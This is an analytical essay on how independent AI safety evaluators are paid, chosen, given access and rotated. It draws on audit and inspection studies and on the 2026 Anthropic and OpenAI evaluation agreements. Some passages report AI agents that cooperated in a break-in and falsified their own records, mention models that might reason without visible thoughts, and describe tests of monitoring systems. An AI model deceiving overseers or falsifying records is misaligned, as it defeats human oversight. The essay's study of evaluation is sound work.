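This pressure can reach an individual evaluator without anyone threatening her. Suppose a group of 20 people gets 40% of its income from one developer, and a harsh report would lower the chance of a renewed contract from 90% to 70%. The group's expected loss is 8% of its income, enough to employ one or two people. The director, who has to find the money for salaries, may ask for milder wording, and a junior evaluator who sees this may soften her next report without being asked. If the developer can also approve team members, she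 faces a more personal risk, because it can exclude her and keep working with her colleagues.

A group that refuses fees still needs access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on an argument from earlier research that people who rely on a company's systems feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access, even when nobody censors them. They also studied 12 African AI evaluation projects, where evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access had at most partial independence. That result follows partly from the definition, since they count an evaluator as independent only if she can test without a provider's approval. It also doesn't show how much dependence changes what evaluators report, which two experiments in other professions measured directly.

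### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested another arrangement. The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system.

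For the other half of the factories, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Separate technical teams repeated a random sample of the measurements, a check known as a backcheck. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

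Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest people.

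The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to roughly the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The Gujarat experiment measured the effect of the whole package, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without the backchecks, or whether a better fee alone would have persuaded some auditors to do the measurements properly. Citing it as proof that developers shouldn't choose their evaluators ignores the backchecks and the change in fees.

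AI evaluation also differs from this kind of audit. Two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but they can reasonably disagree about what a skilled attacker could do with a model. Gujarat's auditors had a legal reason to be in the factory, whereas most AI evaluators need the developer to invite them. The auditors were also inventing numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. An AI evaluator under pressure would more likely run fewer tests or describe a worrying result mildly, which would be harder to catch with a backcheck than a false reading.

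### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

Knowing who the client is may be enough to bias a judgement, even if the pay doesn't depend on the answer. Murrie, Boccaccini, Guarnera and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files, and randomly assigned each expert to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them.

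The experts scored each offender on two standard scales. The Psychopathy Checklist requires judgements about traits such as lack of remorse, while the Static-99R mostly counts facts such as age and past convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The gaps were generally smaller on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for judgement.

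In real trials, lawyers can also look for an expert who already leans their way. The random assignment ruled that out, so the gap must come from what happened after the experts were hired. But the experiment can't separate loyalty to a side from the influence of the lawyer each expert met or the hope of more work. The gap is also a difference between averages, and Murrie and colleagues concluded that only some of the experts were biased.

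An evaluator who works in a developer's office could likewise come to feel she is on the developer's side, even if a foundation pays her. The risk should be greatest where the evidence is most open to interpretation, as it was when Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Allegiance could also bias evaluations in the other direction. A group whose staff and donors worry about AI disasters may lean towards high estimates of risk, and taking no money from developers would not correct that.

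### What the developers promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised "employee-like access". So far, only Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what they promised.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the publication terms quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't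 reveal what was removed.

The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The last restriction could matter a good deal, because an evaluator who can't see the architecture might miss a change that lets a model reason without writing its thoughts down. The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had been discussing such designs. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

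These terms were negotiated. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. An evaluator whose reputation a developer values can evidently win some concessions, though a less well-known group may not. SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

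On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who build them. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

| Agreement | Who pays | Who approves the team | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
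| OpenAI and METR | METR takes no fees for evaluations | Possibly OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Yes, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not stated | Possibly OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff, for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Not stated | Possibly OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Yes, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
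| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | Possibly OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Not stated | Comparable to an employee's, once the work is under way | More limited than METR's so far |
| Anthropic and METR | METR, from its own funds | Not stated | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exceptions | Yes, with narrow redactions and no veto |

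"Possibly OpenAI" is based on a Mother Jones report that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research team and chooses which employees they may talk to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its account of who chooses the employees matches Apollo's own.

Apollo's terms limit what it can do if, for example, an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that her team skipped a safety test. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. If she is, Apollo still can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing,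 but they might not know that it was a skipped test.

OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company has agreed not to hide data merely because it might look bad. The promise is useful, but outsiders will struggle to check it because unflattering information about a new training method is often also a trade secret.

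Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

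The narrow questions depart further from the September pledge than the missing Slack account does. When Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, it said such people could verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four agreements includes that task. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed.

A narrow assignment can still produce good evidence. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. An outsider given only a finished model could not do this. The terms are also better than those METR worked under earlier in the year. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review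 and approve the post, though a communications team has no obvious need to approve a safety finding. METR (2025) accepted a similar condition when it reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an open model, and OpenAI deliberately kept the scope of that review narrow.

OpenAI's agreements give outside evaluators much less access to information and staff than an employee has. They may be a reasonable pilot, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

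### Accenture and Goodfire

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that was already its business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work.

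Even if Anthropic gave its whole $1 billion to Accenture, the yearly $200 million would be 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Accenture could give up the work without much harm. The people doing the evaluations are in a weaker position because they work for Faculty, a much smaller business within Accenture, which could suffer badly from losing the contract. Their superiors may also care more about selling services built on Claude than about one unwelcome safety report.

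A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture plainly fails that test, and it also seems to fail Anthropic's own. According to Clubic, Anthropic said in October that evaluators of the most advanced models should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and favours pooled or government money in the long term (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*), but that preference requires little of it until somebody sets up a fund.

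OpenAI shouldn't count Goodfire's work as an outside check, because helping a developer debug its training runs is closer to consulting. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which they will use to improve their models. thezvi notes that, according to The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, which is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

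### METR's funding and its ties to Anthropic

METR is funded by donations. It doesn't charge developers for evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. This funding arrangement prevents a developer from rewarding METR with money for a favorable report, but the developer can still decline to invite METR back.

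Critics are more worried that evaluators and developers belong to the same small social circle and share too many assumptions to be a real check on each other. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and its team began inside the organisation of Paul Christiano, Amodei's former housemate. METR also helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, which Anthropic was the first to adopt, so METR may have to judge how well a developer applies an idea it promoted.

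Donations can also tie an evaluator to a developer. A donor may own shares in a developer or have made a fortune from one, and a ban on fees from developers wouldn't cover that donor's gifts. An evaluation group could deal with this by publishing its large donors' holdings in the companies it tests.

The usual answer to the personal criticism is that people who once lived or worked together often disagree, and that experience inside a developer is hard to get anywhere else. Both points are true, but they don't show that METR would treat a friend's company exactly as it treats a stranger's. METR's practices offer more reassurance. It prints notes on its independence at the top of reports, including the embarrassing detail about OpenAI's lawyers. The team at Anthropic keeps its work from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects. In October, METR proposed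 that all developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

METR's ties to Anthropic may have affected who got access more than they affected METR's findings. A developer will naturally open its systems first to people it trusts, so the evaluator with the most access also has the closest connections. Anthropic could test for bias by letting a group without such ties analyse some of the same material and publish its own conclusions. Nobody has done this yet, so the suspicion that METR is too lenient with Anthropic has been neither supported nor refuted.

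### Letting someone else choose

If the problem is that developers choose their own evaluators, an obvious remedy is to have someone else choose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. An oversight body would license evaluators. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers, choose an evaluator for each job, and pay the evaluator's organisation as it completed each stage of the work, whatever it found. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't name a replacement.

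All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and people in their field would gain from a compulsory fund, but their case doesn't depend on trusting them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that disliked one agency's rating of their securities could go to another, so agencies that wanted the business had reason to give higher ratings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that removing this choice, along with fixing examiners' pay and checking their work, can change what they report.

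Developers that spend billions on training could easily afford outside evaluations. If five developers each released a model every two months and each evaluation cost $2 million (an invented figure), the bill would be $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. The total would be a lot for a government body, since the US testing centre's entire budget is about $10 million.

Control over the fund is a harder problem, because evaluators would depend on whoever runs it. A fund manager who wanted to please the government might favour lenient groups before a launch the president had praised, and one who feared blame might favour alarmists. Kalkar and colleagues propose an allocation committee whose members serve fixed terms and disclose their conflicts of interest, yearly public audits of the fund's accounts, and a publicly accountable body to approve the budget. They model this on the board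 that oversees American financial auditors. That board collects compulsory fees from companies, and the SEC approves its budget.

Someone still has to appoint the committee. The US government replaced the head of its own testing centre within days, and it could do the same to a fund's managers unless the law made them hard to dismiss. A private body might avoid this, but its money and board would have to come from elsewhere, and it could end up depending on the company it oversees. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from both the US government and carmakers and keeps its funders out of the review of its research. Having two funders with opposed interests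 gives it some protection, because it is harder to please both at once.

A fund also can't guarantee evaluators access to a developer's models. If a developer could refuse the assigned evaluator or give her a stripped-down model, independent payment would achieve little. Kalkar and colleagues want an arbitrator to make binding decisions in disputes over access. They also want evaluators to be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, so that no company could pass by withholding it. The second rule seems especially valuable, and developers could adopt it now without a new law.

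Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified groups. An expert in biological weapons may be unable to find flaws in a monitoring system. The fund would have to select groups with the right skills for each job and then rotate among them, and there might be only one or two. The fewer the candidates, the more control the fund's managers would have over who is chosen, and the more room there would be for favouritism.

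LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts the criticism of developer-chosen verifiers but argues that compulsory liability insurance would be better. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a reason to examine the developer carefully. The idea works best for harms an insurer can afford. If a policy paid out at most $1 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer would cover only 1% of the loss. Insurers might therefore check less carefully for the risk of catastrophes than of ordinary accidents, even though catastrophes are the main reason for testing these models.

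Having a third party assign evaluators and a second team repeat their tests is better supported by evidence than any of the current contracts. However, that evidence comes from tests of chimney emissions, not AI evaluations. The people who would run the fund also need as much protection from the government as evaluators need from developers.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

No law yet sets up such a fund, but several rules deal with evaluators' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It calls for adequate access, time and computing power, and for evaluators to control the scope of their work, their methods and how they present the results. Requiring approval from a developer's press office seems to conflict with evaluators' control over how they present results. Under the standard, anyone who owns shares in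 the developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should not take part in the evaluation.

Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly audits by qualified, independent third parties starting in 2028. There is no public fund to assign and pay these auditors, so developers will presumably hire their own, much as Gujarat's factories did. The law may still make these auditors more careful than those in Gujarat were.

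California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A register makes it easier to see who audits AI systems and whether one firm repeatedly audits the same developer, but it doesn't by itself change who hires the firm. Kalkar and colleagues also list a companion law, SB 813, under which evaluators can earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, though developers don't have to use them. LawAI says SB 813 failed, but it describes a version that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, so the legislature may have passed the bill without that protection.

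Financial auditors face a stricter rule. Since 2002, American law has barred them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, because an auditor with a lucrative consulting contract has more to lose from a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the developers they examine. That ban wouldn't cover Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic, which serves other companies that want to use Claude. The AEF-1 rule on shares wouldn't cover that tie either, or an evaluator who owns no shares but has just applied for a job at the developer.

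## Repeated work with the same developer

Working with the same developer repeatedly can make an evaluator better at finding problems but less willing to report them. On her second visit, she already knows which engineer looks after which system, what the company's internal terms mean and where the last problems were, and she may have made friends there.

An evaluator's judgement can soften for reasons other than friendship. If the developer's staff have always treated a certain kind of alert as noise, she will probably stop asking about it after a few months. She also has her own earlier reports to defend, eight of them after two years if she publishes every quarter. If she finds a serious flaw that was already there last year, she has to admit that she missed it.

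The table uses invented numbers for a developer whose systems contain 100 problems.

| Time with the developer | Problems she finds | Share of those she reports | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40 | 98% | 39 |
| One year | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Five years | 85 | 70% | 60 |

In this example, the evaluator does her best work after a year, when she has learned most of what she needs to know and has not yet grown too close to the staff. How soon to replace her depends on how quickly a newcomer could do the job well. If developers' systems were all much alike, an experienced newcomer might find 75 problems in the first month, so frequent replacement would do little harm. But each replacement means months of weaker work if the developer's systems are unlike anyone else's.

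### Audit firms and audit partners

Accounting researchers have studied this question for decades, and their results differ between audit firms and the individual partners who lead the audits. A firm can audit the same company for many years while changing the lead partner several times. Studies of how long a firm has audited a client have tended to favour long relationships, but there is some evidence against leaving the same partner in charge for too long.

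Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, found lower-quality accounts in the early years after a company hired a new audit firm, and no sign that quality fell in long relationships. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, also found better accounts where the firm had stayed longer. Both teams judged quality largely from accruals, the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash and depends partly on managers' estimates.

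In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) looked instead at the individual partners who led audits of Australian companies. Partners who had led the same audit for a long time were less likely to warn that a company in financial trouble might not survive. Such a warning can frighten lenders and customers, so managers have a strong reason to argue against it. The study found no matching decline in the quality of accruals. Familiarity may do the most harm when an auditor has to give bad news to a client she knows well.

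Both sets of results can be right. A firm that has audited a company for 20 years has all that knowledge in its files, but the partner may have arrived last year and have no loyalty to the managers. So the number of years a firm has spent with a client mostly reflects what the firm has learned, while the number a partner has spent also reflects a personal relationship.

Differences between clients could also explain some of the pattern. Auditors have little reason to leave a company with simple, honest accounts, so long relationships may look good because of the companies in them. A company that has quarrelled with its auditor may hire a new one, which would make new relationships look bad.

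Compulsory rotation avoids part of this problem because a rule, rather than a quarrel, sets the date of the change. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts before publication. Corrections were more frequent in a new partner's first year, as one would expect from a fresh look at the accounts. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, when that partner was as familiar with the client as ever but knew that a successor would soon review the files.

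For AI evaluators, an organisation such as METR is like the audit firm, and the person it sends to a developer is like the partner. METR could keep its knowledge of Anthropic while changing the people it sends there, but only if those people can pass on what they have learned. Developers worried about leaks may make this difficult. Charnock and colleagues discuss security measures that include limits on taking copies off site and rules on how long evaluators may keep their notes. If an evaluator has to delete her notes when she leaves, most of the organisation's knowledge of the developer goes with her. Charnock and colleagues also mention holding the notes in escrow, which would let a successor read them without the developer keeping them.

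### Auditors who return to the same factory

The best evidence on individual visits comes from factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. A large auditing company conducted them, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers followed rules on child labour, forced labour, wages, working hours and safety. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

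Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and about 2.8 fewer at its fourth, probably because factories fixed some of what earlier audits had exposed. Returning auditors would therefore find fewer violations even if they were just as strict. To account for this, Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. They also adjusted for the auditors' age, training and years with the auditing company, to separate the effect of familiarity with a factory from that of general experience.

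After these adjustments, teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, 6.2 instead of 6.5. The auditing company told the researchers that it assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, it was not sending familiar auditors to the factories where it expected fewer problems.

A difference of 0.3 violations per audit means about three violations missing from every ten audits. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, reports contained 0.6 fewer violations, twice the difference linked to familiarity. Each extra training course completed by the best-trained member of a team was associated with 0.14 more violations, so two more courses would roughly make up for a returning auditor. On this evidence, payment is the larger concern when a developer both pays its evaluators and sees the same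 ones every year.

But the loss from habit or loyalty may have been larger than 4%, because returning auditors also knew their way around the site, which should have helped them find more violations. Short and colleagues could not tell whether these auditors overlooked violations or saw them and let them pass. Letting some pass can be reasonable, since an auditor who knows a factory well may ignore an unmarked aisle that nobody uses and spend the time checking the payroll.

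Violation counts can't show whether returning inspectors ignore only trivial faults, because the inspectors decide what to count. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared the results of FDA inspections of medical-device plants with later product recalls, which inspectors do not control. Inspection results predicted recalls less well when the inspector had been to the plant before. That makes it harder to argue that returning inspectors were ignoring only trivial faults.

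Short and colleagues also interviewed managers at several auditing companies. Few were concerned about sending the same people back to a factory, and several pointed out that it made audits faster and cheaper. An evaluation organisation with too few staff would be tempted to send the same evaluators back to a developer for the same reason.

The comparison with AI is weaker for what auditors learn about a site than for any loyalty they develop. The factory auditors in this study answered the same yes-or-no questions at every factory, such as whether an exit was blocked, so a newcomer could do most of the job on the first day. Each AI developer has its own internal systems, and evaluators have no checklist that covers them, so familiarity is probably worth much more in AI. Loyalty may also be stronger, because a factory auditor comes only for a short visit, while an embedded evaluator may have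 lunch with the developer's staff every day for a year.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR's evaluators were not familiar enough with the developers' systems when METR made its first two on-site assessments in 2026. METR published its account of the first, the three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring system, on 26 March.

In three weeks, METR learned something that outsiders could not have known. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said one of the flaws would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another within a day of METR identifying it. But the visit covered only some of what Charnock and colleagues think such an assessment should examine. In its account, METR does not mention checking what happens after the system raises an alarm, such as whether the right people see it and act on it.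 At the time, a second visit was only tentatively planned.

The OpenAI assessment was shorter and dealt with a much bigger event, the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators' understanding changed over time. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for two days each time. Their main evidence was transcripts of what each AI agent wrote and did, and an archive of the messages the agents sent one another.

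| Visit | Records available | State of the team's understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; the full message archive arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with time to search the archive | Roughly when things happened and who wrote some of the messages; still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was |
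| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | The order of events in the agents' large joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had falsified parts of their own records |

If the investigation had ended after two days, the public report would have had no firm conclusions. If it had ended after four, the report would have been based on only about 30% of the relevant activity, according to OpenAI's own check. The team would also not have known that agents had falsified some of the records it was reading. An earlier search for deception had missed this, and the team found it only through further work on the third visit.

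The team had more records as well as more time, and both helped. It had asked for a fuller set after the first visit, but OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time to assemble. OpenAI collected a more complete set after the second visit, and by then the team could estimate how much was missing. An evaluator who visits only once has to accept the developer's selection of evidence or explain that she can't judge it. Returning gives her a better idea of what to ask for, but the developer still has to agree to provide it.

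Wijk and colleagues had six days and relied on AI agents to search the transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The team didn't have time to read and use much of the material from several of the searches, and took a while to notice some of the agents' errors. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledged a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A full investigation would also cover how the behaviour arose during training, which was outside the scope of the six days.

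Wijk and colleagues substantially rewrote their report after each return visit, so returning did not stop them from changing their minds. But the earlier versions were private drafts, and it is much easier to admit a mistake in a draft than to contradict a published report. They also thanked OpenAI's researchers for being forthcoming and collaborative, and spoke with nine of them in some depth. Good relations help evaluators get answers quickly, but over several years they could also make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass the people who had helped her. Nobody can learn much about that risk from three visits in less than three weeks.

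### Continuous presence

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously. Developers keep changing their internal models, permissions and monitoring, so visits every few months leave gaps with no outside scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Evaluators who stay can also see whether the developer's fixes work, and can start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract and learning the systems.

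Regulators in other fields already keep inspectors on site where they consider the danger serious enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present.

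Nuclear inspectors work for the government and can return to it if a company dislikes them. Most AI evaluators work at the developer's invitation, so working with the same developer for a long time would add to pressures that nuclear inspectors largely escape.

Charnock and colleagues accept that long stays at a developer could threaten an evaluator's independence. They suggest that coworkers based outside the developer periodically review her findings. This would help if she had collected good evidence but drawn too mild a conclusion from it. It would help much less if she had stopped asking certain questions, because the reviewers couldn't examine evidence she never collected. Secrecy could also limit these reviews. METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work from other METR staff, so a reviewer would need Anthropic's agreement to see the details.

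### Rotation

Rotation goes further than review, because someone new decides what to look at. The US nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after a fixed period, though the company may keep the same audit firm. Both rules replace the individual while the institution keeps its knowledge, which fits the accounting studies fairly well. California's rules for greenhouse gas reporting are stricter and make companies change the whole verification firm every six years, according to Short and colleagues.

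Charnock and colleagues consider rotating evaluators. Their main worries are that new evaluators would have to learn each developer's systems from the beginning and that there may not be enough qualified people. The independence terms in their summary of recommendations cover editorial control, conflicts of interest and commercial ties, but not rotation.

Anthropic has given six METR employees access. If each stayed for 18 months, METR would have to find four replacements a year for Anthropic alone, and the field would need 12 a year if three developers had teams of that size. Moving people between developers would reduce the need for new recruits, since an evaluator who left Anthropic could use her experience to evaluate OpenAI's systems. But she would know a competitor's systems in detail. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before an evaluator takes a job with a competitor,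 and a developer may be just as unhappy if she goes to evaluate the competitor instead.

An organisation could avoid this by bringing evaluators who work at a developer back to its own office, where they could review other teams' methods or develop new tests. Some might later return to the same developer. A year away would not end an evaluator's friendships there, but she would no longer be responsible for every recent report on the developer.

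Rotation periods from other fields are a poor guide to how long an AI evaluator should work with one developer. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so much of what an inspector learns about it stays useful. An AI developer may replace its main model and the systems around it within months. Some of the evaluator's knowledge then loses its value, but her friendships and her record of past reports remain. This is a reason to rotate people faster in AI than in industries that change more slowly.

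The argument for longer stays is that evaluators need time to become useful. One METR employee examined part of one system in three weeks. If it takes six months to understand a developer well, evaluators who are replaced every year would spend half their term learning. Until someone measures how quickly evaluators learn, a term of one to two years seems a reasonable first guess, and organisations should be willing to change it.

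### Staggered teams

An organisation can keep some familiarity with a developer by replacing team members one at a time. Suppose three evaluators each stay for 18 months. If they all start and leave together, nobody on the team has six months' experience with the developer during the first six months of each term. If one leaves every six months instead, the team always has somebody with at least a year's experience and somebody with less than six months'. Average experience is nine months under both arrangements, but staggering spreads it more evenly over time.

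The person with a year's experience can show the newcomer where to look, but she will also pass on her view of what is normal. In the factory study, Short and colleagues counted a team as familiar if even one member had visited before, and the results were much the same when they looked only at teams of two or more. Every team in a staggered system would count as familiar by that definition. The study did not separate teams with one returning member from teams made up entirely of returning members. Mixing may still help, but the results are no evidence that one newcomer is enough.

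A few simple habits could give the newcomer more influence. She could write down her first impressions before reading the team's earlier reports, and choose some of the first tests herself. The team could publish any disagreement between her and the longer-serving members, and tell every evaluator from the start that a successor will repeat some of her work. In the Chinese audits, partners made more corrections in their final year, when a successor was about to arrive. With a handover every six months, someone on the team would always be close to being replaced.

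An embedded team could also leave some subjects to complete outsiders. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for things that change quickly, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and periodic deep assessments of slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. The embedded team's knowledge of the systems is most useful for following fast changes in monitoring and agents' permissions, but working beside the company's staff makes it hard to judge whether they take safety seriously. Culture changes slowly enough for a visiting team to assess it once a year, and none of the visitors should have worked there before.

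## Years of experience and independent judgement

An evaluator with ten years' experience may find it easier to oppose a release than a first-year evaluator, because she has a reputation and could find another job. She may also be better at telling a dangerous model from a safe one. Counting refusals therefore can't show whether experience makes evaluators more willing to say no or better at judging when they should.

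Suppose ten of 100 models are dangerous. A newcomer objects to ten models, five of which are dangerous. A veteran objects to the same ten and to ten more. If she is only bolder and picks the extra ten at random, she will catch about half a dangerous model more on average and delay nine or ten safe ones. If she is more skilled, her extra objections will include most of the five dangerous models that the newcomer missed. She objects twice as often as the newcomer in both cases, so the number of objections alone doesn't show whether she is bolder or more skilled.

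### Following the crowd

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers a model of why people suppress their doubts. Managers decide one after another whether to invest, and nobody knows which of them are able. Able managers tend to receive the same information because they are all observing something real, while the others receive noise. A manager who agrees with the previous one therefore looks able. If managers who made the same decision turn out to be wrong, people can blame bad luck that misled able managers too, but a manager who was wrong alone has no such excuse. A manager may therefore copy the earlier decision even when her own information points the other way.

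Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers will usually herd in its model even if able managers don't share the same information. An invented AI example shows why. Earlier tests have persuaded everyone that an AI model is 80% likely to be safe. Another evaluator then runs her own test, which is right 70% of the time, and it indicates danger. She should now put the chance of danger at 37%. But if her colleagues will judge her only by whether her verdict proves right, she will still say "safe", because that is more likely to be correct. The approver then never hears about the 37% risk, which is far above any sensible limit.

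An approver could avoid much of this by asking evaluators for a probability instead of a verdict, and having them write it down before they see anyone else's. The evaluator could then report 37% without claiming that everyone else was wrong.

Experience should weaken the urge to conform. In Holmström's model, early results affect a reputation most, so being wrong alone harms a junior evaluator's reputation more than a veteran's. But a junior can also have reasons to stand out. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes repeated decisions about one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, a large change suggests that she has learned something, so she changes more than her information justifies. Later, a large change would suggest that her earlier decisions were poor, so she changes too little.

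For example, an evaluator in her first months might find evidence that raises her estimate of a risk from 2% to 5%, but report 8%. Five years later, she might report 3% on the same evidence, so the approver gets a wrong number both times.

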